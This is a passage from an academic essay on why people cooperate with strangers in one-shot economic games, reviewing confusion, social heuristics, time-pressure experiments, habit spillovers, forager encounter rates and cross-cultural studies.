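All of this assumes that players understand how their choices affect their payoffs, but in public goods games many may not. Fehr and Henrich report that when Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr sorted players by how their contributions depended on those of others, about 50 percent gave more when others gave more, roughly 30 percent gave nothing whatever others did, and the remaining 20 percent followed other patterns. Economists call the first group conditional cooperators and treat their behavior as a sign of reciprocity.

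In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play a public-goods game with computers. The players knew that their groupmates were machines and that nobody else would gain from their contributions. They still divided into the same types as players in games with people, including a large group that "cooperated" more when the computers contributed more. People who did this with computers also tended to do it with humans. Players who misunderstood how to earn the most money contributed more, and passing the standard test questions did not guarantee understanding. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had made a similar comparison in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), and attributed about half of all contributions to confusion.

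Defenders of social preferences accept that some players are confused but dispute how many. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), Guangrong Wang, Jianbiao Li and colleagues gave players more training and directly tested whether they knew which choice would earn them the most. These players contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that even the contributions players made with computers may come from social norms.

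That suggestion matters for the misfire hypothesis. Someone who reciprocates with a machine may have misread the payoffs. But she may also understand them and match what others do out of habit, because the game looks like a group project. In the second case, her cooperation is an especially clear misfire, since a computer has no welfare and no memory, and playing with computers is then not a neutral baseline for measuring confusion. Burton-Chellew and colleagues' finding that contributions go together with misunderstanding supports the first explanation, but a player who chose out of habit might also justify the choice afterwards with a mistaken theory of the game.

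The decline of contributions over repeated rounds does not settle whether people treat one-shot games as repeated ones. Fehr and Henrich explain the decline without appealing to learning or fatigue. Conditional cooperators tend to give somewhat less than they expect from others, and selfish players give nothing. If half the players give 80 percent of the average they expect, the rest give nothing, and everyone expects an average of 50, the actual average is 20. If everyone then expects 20, the next average is 8. Cooperation collapses although no player has changed her rule or learned anything about the payoffs.

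Confusion is a much less plausible explanation for workers' effort in Gächter and Falk's experiment. A worker has already received her wage when she chooses her effort, and a table shows her what each level costs. She can see without any strategic reasoning that the lowest level leaves her with the most money. The students had answered control questions correctly. Burton-Chellew and colleagues' results make that weaker evidence that they understood the game, but the students also had ten or twenty rounds to notice a mistake and did not move towards the minimum. Misunderstanding may explain about half of the cooperation in one-shot public goods games, but this tells us little about gift exchange or the dictator game.

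### A rule of thumb for exchange

In *Social exchange and reciprocity*, Toko Kiyonari, Shigehito Tanida and Toshio Yamagishi (2000) designed a test of whether people cooperate out of confusion or out of a habit of exchange. In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, a player has to think about what her partner might do. In a sequential one, the second player already knows the first player's choice, so she is simply choosing between two sums of money and cannot influence her partner's choice. If people cooperate because the game confuses them, second players should cooperate less than players who move simultaneously.

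Kiyonari, Tanida and Yamagishi found the reverse in one-shot games with Japanese students. Second players who learned that their partner had cooperated cooperated more often than players in the simultaneous game. The researchers attribute this to a social exchange heuristic, a rule of thumb that leads people who depend on each other to treat their situation as an exchange in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome. A partner's cooperation is about the clearest sign of an exchange, so learning of it should trigger the heuristic more strongly. Yamagishi later justified the heuristic in much the same way as error management theorists do, arguing that in real exchanges it is worse to assume wrongly that one can get away with cheating than to assume wrongly that one can't.

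The comparison is strong evidence against simple confusion but weaker evidence for a heuristic, because strong reciprocators would also cooperate more once they knew that their partner had been kind. Players in the simultaneous game may hold back because they fear being the only one to cooperate, a fear that second players don't have. To distinguish a heuristic from a considered preference, researchers must show that people would choose differently if they thought longer or had other habits. Experiments with time pressure are based on this idea.

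### What players report believing

The most direct way to find out whether players treat a one-shot game as repeated is to ask them. Fehr and Henrich did so after a series of anonymous public goods experiments with 120 participants. They first explained that instructions are sometimes unclear and that people do not always believe them, which made it easier to admit doubt. Participants then answered yes or no to whether they had assumed they would meet three new people in every round, and whether they had assumed the others would not learn who they were. Ninety-six percent said yes to both. Gächter and Falk's participants also accepted the matching procedure when asked afterwards.

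Answers like these make it unlikely that players simply distrust experimenters or misunderstood the instructions, but they are less useful for ruling out small doubts. A player who is 90 percent sure of her anonymity will still answer yes, yet the break-even probability can be about 6 percent or lower. The yes-or-no question therefore cannot detect doubts of the size that error management requires.

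Nettle and colleagues used a finer measure, asking students to rate how anonymous their decision had felt on a seven-point scale. The average was about 4.5, close to the middle, and individual answers varied widely. These students sat behind a curtain and put their gifts in an envelope, which is more privacy than most laboratory games provide. Students who felt only partly anonymous did not necessarily believe that someone would find out what they gave, and the researchers could in fact link each gift to the giver's sex and to the posters the giver had seen. Still, the ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all participants are certain they are anonymous.

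Asking participants for a probability, and paying them for accurate answers, would narrow the gap between these two measures. If generous players reported a higher chance of recognition than selfish ones, that would support error management, although generous people may also be more inclined to expect good relationships in general. If generous players reported no chance of recognition and gave anyway, error management could explain their giving only through the hidden estimate that Delton and colleagues propose, which questionnaires can't measure.

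## Experiments on intuition, deliberation and habit

If people give because of an estimate they cannot report, experimenters have to test for it indirectly. They can hurry players into acting on their first inclination, before they have thought the game through. They can also vary players' recent experience and see whether their inclinations change. David Rand and his colleagues have used both methods to test their social heuristics hypothesis.

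According to this hypothesis, people learn in daily life which ways of treating others usually benefit themselves, and these become default responses that need little thought. Someone with a steady job, regular customers and neighbours who gossip usually benefits from cooperating. She therefore enters the laboratory inclined to cooperate, although the one-shot game differs from almost every situation she has learned from. If she stops to think, she notices that nobody can respond to her choice, and she keeps the money. Rand and Nowak (2013), in *Human cooperation*, describe one-shot cooperation as the overgeneralisation of strategies learned under direct reciprocity and under indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others.

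Like the mismatch hypothesis, this account treats one-shot cooperation as a misfire. But here the disposition can form within a lifetime, and it misfires because the laboratory differs from the participant's everyday life, rather than from the ancestral past. People who move to a different environment should therefore acquire different habits. Deliberation should also reduce cooperation in one-shot games but not in repeated ones, where habit and calculation lead to the same choice. The mismatch hypothesis implies neither prediction, because an evolved feeling might survive any amount of thought, just as a visual illusion can persist after the viewer knows it is one.

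### What it is worth to stop and think

Bear and Rand (2016) asked in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* whether selection would produce minds that work this way. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restated the 2016 model and then extended it in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*.

Two agents meet. With probability p the encounter is repeated, or has some other future consequence such as a damaged reputation. Otherwise it is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The model represents a repeated encounter by a single set of payoffs, in which each agent earns b − c if both cooperate and 0 if either defects. The defector earns nothing because she forfeits the later rounds, and her partner loses nothing because he soon stops cooperating.

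An agent that relies on intuition cannot tell the two kinds of encounter apart, so it responds the same way in both. It can always tell them apart by deliberating, but this reduces its payoff. The reduction varies between encounters, because an agent may have plenty of time in one and be busy in another, and every value from 0 to a maximum d is equally likely. Each agent inherits an intuitive response, a deliberate response to each kind of encounter, and a threshold T, the largest reduction it will accept in order to deliberate.

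If b = 3, c = 1 and d = 1, and partners cooperate in repeated encounters, an agent acting on intuition gains 2 by cooperating in a repeated encounter and loses 1 by cooperating in a one-shot encounter. Cooperating is the better intuition when 2p > 1 − p, so p must be above one third. In general, the condition is p × b > c, which is the condition for tit-for-tat with p in place of w.

Deliberating helps this agent only by letting it defect in one-shot encounters. Defecting saves c, and an encounter is one-shot with probability 1 − p, so the agent should deliberate only when doing so reduces its payoff by no more than T = c(1 − p). If c is 1 and p is 0.6, T is 0.4. The agent then deliberates in 40 percent of encounters and cooperates in 60 percent of one-shot encounters. As repeated encounters become more common, deliberation is useful less often, so the agent cooperates more with people it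 will never meet again.

Bear and Rand call this agent a dual-process cooperator. The other kind that evolves is the intuitive defector, which always defects and never deliberates. A population of intuitive defectors is stable at any p, because a lone cooperator gains nothing by cooperating. But selection favours dual-process cooperators once repeated encounters are common enough. With the payoffs above, they earn more than intuitive defectors in an evenly split population when p is above about 0.41.

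Agents that defect by default and use deliberation to cooperate never evolve in this model. Deliberating helps such an agent only in repeated encounters where its partner also deliberates. Suppose p is 0.3 and partners deliberate half the time. Deliberating is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3, so the agent should do it in 30 percent of encounters. If partners deliberate 30 percent of the time, the agent should do so only 18 percent of the time, and repeating this calculation drives the rate down to zero.

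Like Delton and colleagues' simulations, this model describes selection over generations, whereas the social heuristics hypothesis is about learning. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) models agents that learn, becoming more likely to repeat the choices that have worked best for them. The same two strategies emerge, intuitive defection where repeated interaction is unlikely and dual-process cooperation where it is likely, so habits of this kind could form through experience alone.

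### Changing the model's assumptions

*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) shows that a central result depends on the assumption that all costs of deliberating are equally likely. With other distributions of these costs, evolution can produce agents that defect by default and deliberate in order to cooperate when the encounter has future consequences.

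Suppose that the cost in the example above is almost always very close to 0.5, which leaves the average unchanged. If partners nearly always deliberate, deliberating is worth nearly 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. This is more than it usually costs, so agents keep deliberating and the slide towards zero never begins. Costs that cluster around a typical value seem at least as realistic as costs spread evenly over a range, so evolutionary theory alone gives little reason to expect that people's first inclination is to be kind.

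An earlier abstract by Jagau and van Veelen (2016), for *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, describes two other changes. When agents play out the repeated game round by round, they can wait to see whether it continues instead of giving up part of their payoff to find out. Hesitant strategies benefit from the same option in Delton and colleagues' model. And if agents can see whether a partner deliberates, they can benefit from choosing not to deliberate themselves. Someone who helps without considering what she might gain by refusing is a more attractive partner, and Evans and Rand (2018) report that people consider quick cooperators more trustworthy than slow ones. Helping quickly might therefore be a way of earning trust as well as a habit.

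In Bear, Kagan and Rand's model, both intuition and deliberation can make mistakes. If deliberation is only 90 percent accurate, an agent that deliberates will sometimes mistake a valuable relationship for a one-shot encounter and ruin it by defecting. When the benefit of cooperation is four times its cost, agents stop deliberating and cooperate with everyone once more than three quarters of encounters are repeated. This applies the error-management argument to deliberation. If intuition can partly distinguish repeated from one-shot encounters, agents may evolve to cooperate or defect based on their first impression and deliberate to correct it.

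None of these changes produces an agent that thinks about a one-shot encounter and decides to cooperate. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object to leaving altruism out of the model. The model does not account for Gächter and Falk's workers, who kept rewarding generous wages over many one-shot rounds. It can explain the part of one-shot cooperation that disappears when people deliberate, and experiments have to measure how large that part is.

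### Ten seconds to decide

Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published the best-known test in 2012, in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. Strangers in groups of four played an anonymous, one-round public goods game. Some had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. The hurried players contributed more. Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models.

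Later results were mixed. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014), Jeremy Cone and Rand found the effect even in games they presented as competitions. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues found no effect, and Peter Verkoeijen and Samantha Bouwmeester found none either. In *Registered Replication Report* (2017), Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 repetitions of one of the original experiments, with methods and analyses fixed in advance.

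Their answer depends on whom one counts. Many hurried participants missed the deadline, and the original analysis left them out. The figures below show how many percentage points more of their money the hurried participants contributed:

| Participants included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who obeyed the time limit | 15.31 | 10.37 |

Leaving out those who disobeyed removes people who did not receive the treatment, but it can also make the groups less comparable. In the replication, about 66 percent of the hurried participants took longer than ten seconds, whereas only 7.5 percent of the others failed to wait. The second row therefore compares the quickest third of one group with nearly all of the other. If quick people are more generous for any reason, a difference will appear even when time pressure has no effect.

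Suppose that 50 people in every 100 contribute everything and 50 contribute nothing, however long they have to decide. Suppose also that 20 of the contributors and 14 of the others can decide within ten seconds. The average contribution is then 20/34, or 59 percent, among the people who meet the deadline, and about 50 percent among those told to wait. The difference is nine points, close to the ten in the replication, even though the time limit changed nobody's decision.

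Counting everyone avoids this bias because chance alone decides who is in which group, but it dilutes any real effect if most people ignore the deadline. Even so, a ten-point effect confined to the third who obeyed should have raised the average by about 3.5 points, but the replication found a tiny difference in the other direction. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that the results fit selection bias and no causal effect.

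In 2018, Ozan Isler, John Maule and Chris Starmer ran a stricter test, using a procedure that got participants to obey the time limits and checking that they understood the game. Participants cooperated more under time pressure. The failure of the earlier procedure therefore does not prove that intuition has no effect, though one positive experiment is modest evidence compared with the results from 21 laboratories.

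### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Besides limiting time, experimenters have tried to make people rely on intuition by giving them a demanding mental task to do at the same time, tiring them out beforehand, or asking them to follow their feelings. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies that used time limits or these other methods, covering 17,647 participants in total. In games where selfishness always pays best, cooperation was 17.3 percent higher when intuition had more influence. In games where cooperating could be in a player's own interest, there was no significant difference.

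*Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a summary from APS, the association that published the study, quotes Rand's view that this contrast is the key finding. He has a point, because many theories could accommodate a general increase in kindness, but few predict no increase specifically when kindness benefits the person showing it.

Amanda Kvarven and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020), which covers 82 experiments and 29,315 participants. The overall effect was still positive but much smaller, and no reliable effect remained without six experiments that urged participants to rely on emotion instead of reason.

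The dispute is largely about whether the analysis should include studies that tell people to decide from the heart. Rand's hypothesis concerns automatic responses, and this instruction seems a natural way to elicit them. But people may hear it as a request to be nice, and someone who consciously chooses to act on sympathy is not necessarily falling back on habit. If intuition were responsible, distraction and time pressure should also have increased cooperation. Rand found no sign of publication bias in three statistical checks, but these checks can only detect missing studies, not how an instruction affects the people who receive it.

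Isler, Gächter, Maule and Starmer (2021) compared two versions of a public goods game with the same payoffs. In one, players put money into a common pool. In the other, the pool starts full and players decide how much to take out. Deliberation tended to increase the number of players who contributed nothing in the first version, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts, but it made players more cooperative in the second.

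Confusion could explain the first result, since mistakes there can only raise contributions. It can't explain the second, because mistakes should also have made hurried players leave too much in the pool, but they took more. A defender of the hypothesis might reply that daily life teaches people to help with joint projects but also to take what is on offer. Yet the models imply that thinking about a one-shot game should never increase cooperation, whatever habit the player starts with. Isler and colleagues instead attribute most cooperation in both versions to strong reciprocity, specifically a preference for cooperating when others do.

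### Creating a habit and moving it

Time pressure at best reveals a habit that participants already have, but Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tried to create one in *Habits of Virtue*. In their experiment, 96 people at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in one of two environments, then all played the same one-shot games.

| | Long games | Short games |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation probability | 7/8 | 1/8 |
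| Average rounds with each partner | 8 | 1.14 |
| Earnings when both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Earnings from defecting on a cooperator | 5 | 6 |
| Earnings when both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Number of partners | 10 | 45 |
| Total rounds | 53 | 51 |

A player who cooperates while her partner defects earns 0 in either environment. In the short games, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 immediately and risks future cooperation worth only 3 × 1/7, or about 0.43, so no cooperative equilibrium exists. Participants cooperated in about 71 percent of their decisions in the long games and 15 percent in the short ones. Those in the short games started with more money so that differences in earnings would not affect the next part of the experiment.

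The one-shot games followed directly. Participants chose what to do in every role of a public goods, trust, dictator and ultimatum game, and learned no results until the end. They knew nothing about how their new partners had played earlier. The figures are percentages of the most a player could give, except in the last row, where the choice was all or nothing:

| Decision | After short games | After long games |
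|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | 9.5 | 22.7 |
| Contribution to the public good | 26.2 | 39.5 |
| Amount returned in the trust game | 22.1 | 33.7 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 35.0 | 38.3 |
| First players who handed over their money in the trust game | 46.2 | 54.6 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Less than twenty minutes of play made dictators' gifts more than twice as large in one group as in the other. The smallest significant difference was in ultimatum offers, where even a selfish player has good reason to offer something.

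Beliefs about other people explain part of this. After long games, first players in the trust game expected to get back 48 units out of a possible 150, compared with 33 after short games. A dictator's earnings do not depend on what anyone else does, but she may be more willing to give if she thinks people like the recipient would have done the same for her. To make this less likely, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 participants, in which the recipients had played no earlier games and received nothing except the gift. Dictators gave 27.4 percent after a cooperative environment and 16.5 percent after an uncooperative one.

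The online result is good evidence that recent experience affects how people treat complete outsiders, but it doesn't show whether game length matters. Every game had a continuation probability of 0.8, and the environments differed only in whether the partners played tit-for-tat or always defected. The Harvard experiment did not isolate game length either, because its short games also had a higher reward for defecting and many more partners. Participants probably stopped cooperating in those games mainly because they were short, since defecting would have earned more even with the lower reward. But the design cannot show how much each difference contributed to participants' later generosity.

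Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment also has no group that went straight to the one-shot games, so the difference between its groups could mean that the long games made people kinder or that the short games made them meaner. Dictators usually give around 30 percent, and both Harvard groups gave less, which suggests that the short games caused most of the difference. Peysakhovich and Rand expect people from countries with strong institutions to arrive with habits like those of the long-game group. If so, the experiment mainly weakened a disposition that participants already had, and it gives no direct evidence of how they acquired it.

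### Who carried the habit over

After the games, participants took a cognitive reflection test of three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, the ages of Mark and Adam add up to 28, and Mark is 20 years older. Adam is 4, but many people answer 8. Peysakhovich and Rand use mistakes on the test as a sign that someone tends to follow intuition.

The 65 participants who made at least one mistake accounted for the carry-over. In regression estimates averaged over the five decisions, they gave about 25 percent after short games and 41 percent after long ones. The 31 who made no mistakes gave about 36 percent after short games and 33 percent after long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

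This fits the idea that experience reshapes intuition more than considered judgement. It fits less well with the other half of the hypothesis, that deliberation leads people to the selfish choice, because the reflective participants were not especially selfish. They gave less than the intuitive ones after long games but more after short games. Reflection seems to have protected them from the influence of the games they had just played, leaving them fairly generous. This reading is tentative, because there were only 31 people and the test also measures mathematical skill. But such results would be unlikely if cooperation were a mistake that clear thinking corrects.

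In another experiment, with 122 new participants, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether the habit extended to enforcing cooperation. Participants could pay to reduce the earnings of a player in a game in which they had no stake. After long games they punished selfish players more, and again the effect appeared only among intuitive participants. People who cooperate more are not generally more willing to punish on behalf of others, so Peysakhovich and Rand argue that participants had absorbed a norm about how one should behave and had not just become used to giving. After long games, participants also agreed more strongly that most people can be trusted.

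These results call for caution, partly because everyone in a session played in the same environment and the main experiment had only three sessions of each kind. A few people can change how everyone else in a session plays. In the punishment experiment, persistent defectors in two of the long-game sessions reduced cooperation among everyone around them, and the overall rate there was only 58 percent.

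### How long it lasts

Peysakhovich and Rand acknowledge that earlier attempts to carry cooperation over from one game to another had mixed results. Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck found no difference in one-shot trust games between people who had previously played with strangers and people who had played with a lasting partner. David Cooper and Carol Stockman found only small, brief effects of earlier experience on a public goods game. But Holger Herz and Dmitry Taubinsky reported that experience of a competitive market made people care less about fairness in ultimatum games, and that the effect lasted.

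In *Examining Spillovers Between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games Played in the Laboratory* (2018), Antonio Arechar, Maryam Kouchaki and Rand looked more closely at what happens when people move between long and short games. Each participant played both, in one order or the other. Those who moved from long to short games cooperated more than usual at first, but this soon wore off. Those who moved from short to long games cooperated at a high rate from the first long game. Only the habit of cooperating carried over, which suggests that participants already leaned towards cooperation, perhaps because of life outside the laboratory.

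Other experimenters have replaced repetition with a central authority that punishes people who do not cooperate. Participants who played under this authority gave more in a later dictator game than those who played without punishment. The second group serves as a control, but not a neutral one, because seeing cooperation collapse without punishment may itself discourage giving. Central punishment did not directly make participants more willing to punish others later, so there is better evidence that generosity carries over than that norm enforcement does.

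Peysakhovich and Rand respond to the rapid fading by arguing that people outside the laboratory rarely leave the environment that trained them. Colleagues and neighbours who reward cooperation every day renew a person's habit before a few anonymous encounters can weaken it. The fading may also reflect disappointment with selfish partners, as in public goods games, rather than a weaker habit.

Giving to a passive stranger avoids this problem because there is no partner to disappoint the giver. Participants invited to share money anonymously in two separate laboratory sessions gave less in the second, as one would expect if experience of anonymity weakens a habit from daily life. But some may have felt that they had done their share the first time. Gächter and Falk's workers showed no such decline, perhaps because repaying a wage depends less on the prospect of a return than an unprompted gift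 does.

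## Evidence from small-scale societies and everyday encounters

If recently played games can change how people treat strangers, the environment in which human dispositions formed must matter too. The mismatch hypothesis assumes that ancestral people rarely met anyone they would not meet again, while error management assumes only that enough of the strangers they met came back. Nobody can observe those meetings, but anthropologists have recorded how recent hunter-gatherers (foragers) travel, visit and fight.

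### Strangers in forager life

Delton and colleagues describe ancestral life as full of repeat encounters, often over decades, and cite Robert Kelly's survey of foraging societies. Fehr and Henrich cite the same book to show how much those societies differ, and argue that dealings with strangers were common and sometimes deadly. Both accounts can be right, because someone with lifelong companions may still meet outsiders. The two groups disagree about what share of encounters was with strangers.

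Fehr and Henrich's argument requires only encounters in which another meeting was too unlikely to make cooperation worthwhile, even if it was still possible. The chance of meeting again needed to make cooperation worthwhile rises with the gain from defecting. When survival is at stake, that gain can be so large that the required chance approaches 1, and then even neighbours may have reason to defect.

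Much of their evidence comes from the !Kung, one of the San peoples of the Kalahari. Severe droughts struck the region about twice a century, so an average person lived through one. In the drought of 1952, seven San groups converged on a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory and were unlikely to use again. They had to either share water and food or fight over them with people they would probably never see again.

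People also met strangers in ordinary years. A !Kung adult with grown children had about 24 partners in hxaro, a system of long-term exchange, and in hard times families travelled up to 200 kilometres to stay with one of them for weeks. Visitors shared meat and water with the partner's whole camp, which Fehr and Henrich count as cooperation with people the visitors seldom met. That conclusion seems hasty, because a guest who refused to share would embarrass her host, whom she expected to need again.

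The Australian cases are harder to explain away. Pintupi men and women who grew up as full-time foragers told the anthropologist Fred Myers about meeting complete strangers in the desert. Some meetings ended in an exchange of goods or news, and others in violence. Many Australian groups had elaborate rituals for bringing a stranger into camp, and usually killed strangers who did not perform them. In North America, Tlingit raiders from the Alaskan panhandle travelled as far south as Puget Sound.

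Danger of this kind can reverse the argument from error management. In the simulations, trusting the wrong stranger wastes one favour. Suppose cooperating also carries a one in twenty chance of losing 100, while refusing is safe. The expected loss from cooperating then rises from 1 to 6. A ten-round relationship is still worth 18 after the first favour, so the probability of such a relationship needed to break even rises from one in eighteen to one in three. Selection would then favour wariness towards anyone who might be a raider, and generosity only towards people who were plainly harmless.

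Fehr and Henrich also point to other primates. Chimpanzees on patrol attack strangers from neighbouring groups, and primates in zoos, which often live in unnaturally large groups, do not start treating strangers as partners. They ask why, if small-group life left humans with a disposition that misfires, it did not do the same to chimpanzees. This evidence is weaker than the ethnographic evidence, because a disposition to trade favours can misfire only in a species that has one. Krasnow and colleagues' answer, that humans gain far more from exchange, also applies here.

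Fehr and Henrich admit that their survey lacks systematic rigour, because systematic evidence does not exist. They show convincingly that foragers met strangers when it mattered, but not what share of a forager's dealings were with strangers. They disagree about that share with Delton and colleagues, who think that even an estimate that 10 percent of encounters were one-shot is probably ten times too high.

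### How often foragers met again

Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, analysed who lived with whom among 5,067 people in 32 foraging societies. The average person lived in a band with about 28 adults, most of them genetically unrelated. Both men and women might stay in the band they were born into or leave it. Versions of the mismatch hypothesis that treat the ancestral band as an extended family therefore rest on a mistaken assumption, but unrelated people who live together can still reciprocate.

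Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, studied how much people from different bands interacted by interviewing Ache foragers in Paraguay and Hadza foragers in Tanzania. They picked adults at random from the whole population and asked others of the same sex whether they had ever talked with that person, shared meat with them, slept in the same camp and so on. The interviews covered 1,201 pairs. The Ache answered about the years before peaceful contact with outsiders in the 1970s, and the Hadza about the previous seven years.

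| | Ache | Hadza |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who had ever talked in the period | 87% | 40% |
| Pairs who had ever shared meat in the period | 87% | 26% |
| Estimated chance of talking in a given year | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Estimated chance of sharing meat in a given year | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| Men with whom a man talks in a lifetime | 290 | 427 |

Hill and colleagues estimate that a forager interacts with about a thousand people in a lifetime, including children and the opposite sex. A male chimpanzee interacts with about 21 other adult males. Much of the difference comes from humans' longer lives. Two foragers who reach adulthood at the same time can expect about 27 years in which both are alive, compared with six for two male chimpanzees.

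Fehr and Henrich estimate from the distances between spouses' birthplaces that a !Kung adult looking for a mate covered an area with about 1,500 inhabitants, and they call it essentially impossible to maintain repeated dealings with so many people. Among the Ache and Hadza, at least, a large population did not prevent people from meeting again. The yearly rates above imply that over 27 years a random Ache pair would share meat about six more times, and a random Hadza pair 1.4 more times. Both figures exceed the half a further round at which cooperation breaks even when the benefit is three times the cost.

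The rates also help answer the objection that a newcomer could defect first and make up for it later. Cooperating at once beats that strategy if the chance of a second round is above one third and partners punish a bad start at least once. A random Hadza pair has roughly a three in four chance of sharing meat again if both live another 27 years. That leaves some margin above one third, which matters because the averages include relatives and people who take part in the same rituals. Pairs with no such tie, who are closest to being strangers, meet less often, particularly among the Hadza.

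However, Hill and colleagues asked only about members of the same ethnic group. Both the Ache and the Hadza had hostile relations with their neighbours and no long-distance trade, so the interviews show that an Ache was likely to meet an unfamiliar Ache again, but they are not evidence about the foreigner in the desert.

The claim about 10 percent can still be checked roughly. The simulations count pairs rather than meetings, so the relevant number is how many different people someone meets only once. If someone has lasting dealings with a thousand people, one-shot partners make up 1 percent of all their partners if they meet ten in a lifetime, and 10 percent if they meet 111. Seven San bands of the usual 25 or so members total about 175 people, so someone could meet ten one-shot partners in a single drought. For people like the !Kung, 1 percent looks too low and 10 percent looks quite possible.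 This weakens the mismatch hypothesis more than error management, whose main results come from simulations in which half of all pairs were one-shot.

### Recent foragers and the distant past

All of this evidence uses people of the last century or two as a guide to people who lived tens of thousands of years ago, because there are few alternatives. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, explains that stone-age artefacts record how technology changed but allow only limited inferences about social life. Living foragers provide rich information about social life but little about how it changed.

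Recent foragers are also unrepresentative of earlier ones. Farmers took the best land over the past 10,000 years, and most of the foragers anthropologists have studied lived in deserts, dense forests and other places that farmers did not want. Foragers in richer places formed denser and more complex societies, some with chiefs and slaves. In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022) reject the common assumption that everyone lived in small, mobile, egalitarian bands until farming began. They review archaeological and ethnographic evidence that some foragers lived in large, settled communities with marked inequalities long before then.

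Fehr and Henrich think that richer societies would make the mismatch hypothesis do even worse, but that does not necessarily follow. A large settlement contains more strangers, but its residents stay put, so any two of them are more likely to meet again than two wanderers are. The rate at which people met strangers may also have changed over time. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* mentions a proposal that populations were fragmented in the Middle Palaeolithic and became better connected in the Upper Palaeolithic, which began roughly 50,000 years ago. If so, there was no single ancestral rate to which a fixed disposition could have adapted. A disposition that adjusted to local conditions would have done better, and both error management and norm psychology allow for one.

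### Games in fifteen societies

If people adjust to local conditions, their play in games should show it. For *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), Joseph Henrich and a large team of anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of these societies they also ran the public goods and dictator games. People in none of the societies played as if they cared only about money, but play varied much more between these societies than between groups of students in different countries.

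Among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon and cooperate little outside the family, the average offer was about a quarter of the stake, and responders almost never rejected one. Whale hunters at Lamalera in Indonesia, who divide each catch by detailed rules, offered more than half on average. Some Au and Gnau villagers in Papua New Guinea also offered more than half, and responders rejected some of these offers. In these societies, accepting a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation.

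Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where everyday work depended more on cooperation with people outside the family. Individual wealth, age and sex did not consistently predict offers. The researchers concluded that players often treated the unfamiliar game as a familiar situation.

In the sample, Ache proposers offered about half on average, while Hadza proposers offered about a third. People from different bands also share meat more often among the Ache than among the Hadza, which fits the idea that people are more generous when they are more likely to meet again. But two societies are far too few to establish a connection, and the Ache also have strong rules about distributing meat, so norm psychology also predicts that they would offer more.

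In 2010 Henrich and colleagues published results from a second round of games, played in 15 populations, in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They measured market integration as the share of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. Offers rose with this share. In the statistical model, dictator and ultimatum offers are roughly 20 percentage points higher in a society that buys all its food and has a world religion than in one that buys none and has a local religion.

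The people who gave most in these studies were those used to buying from and selling to people they hardly know. This is a problem for the view that laboratory generosity comes from a disposition left over from small groups. Players generally had an anonymous partner from their own community, and people in the smallest and most self-contained societies were the most likely to deal with that partner again outside the study. On that view, they should have been the most generous. Henrich and colleagues take the result as evidence that fairness towards strangers depends on norms that grew up with markets and large religions.

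Delton and colleagues disputed that reading the same year in a letter to *Science*, *Evolution of fairness: rereading the data*. The reading is open to dispute because people who buy their food also handle money daily and meet more officials and visitors, so dividing cash with an unseen partner may mean something different to them. People also learn from market trade that strangers can be worth dealing with. Someone whose default adjusts to experience would become more generous after years of profitable exchange, without learning any norm of fairness.

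Raihani and Bshary object more generally that many cross-cultural studies visited only one or a few communities in each society, so they could not distinguish differences between cultures from differences between villages. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011), Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace compared villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Cooperation varied about as much between these villages as earlier researchers had found between whole cultures, and village demography and ecology explained some of the variation. Daniel Nettle and colleagues found differences even within one city.

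The variation between villages weakens the case that broad culture sets the level of generosity, and it contradicts a universal level just as plainly. It favours explanations in which people respond to local conditions, though norms can also differ between neighbouring villages.

### Casino chips, envelopes and wallets

In all these games, somebody explained the rules and then waited for a decision, which may have suggested that giving was expected. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013), in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, removed that suggestion. At bus stops in Las Vegas, an assistant posing as a passer-by told someone waiting there that he was late for the airport and had no time to cash in his casino chips, then gave that person 20 dollars' worth. A second assistant waited at the same stop as the potential recipient. In one version, the first assistant mentioned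 that the two people waiting could split the chips.

When Winking and Mizer ran a dictator game at bus stops without telling people it was an experiment, nobody shared anything. When they told people it was an experiment, people gave the usual amounts. The 30 percent that dictators usually give therefore seems to depend heavily on knowing they are in an experiment.

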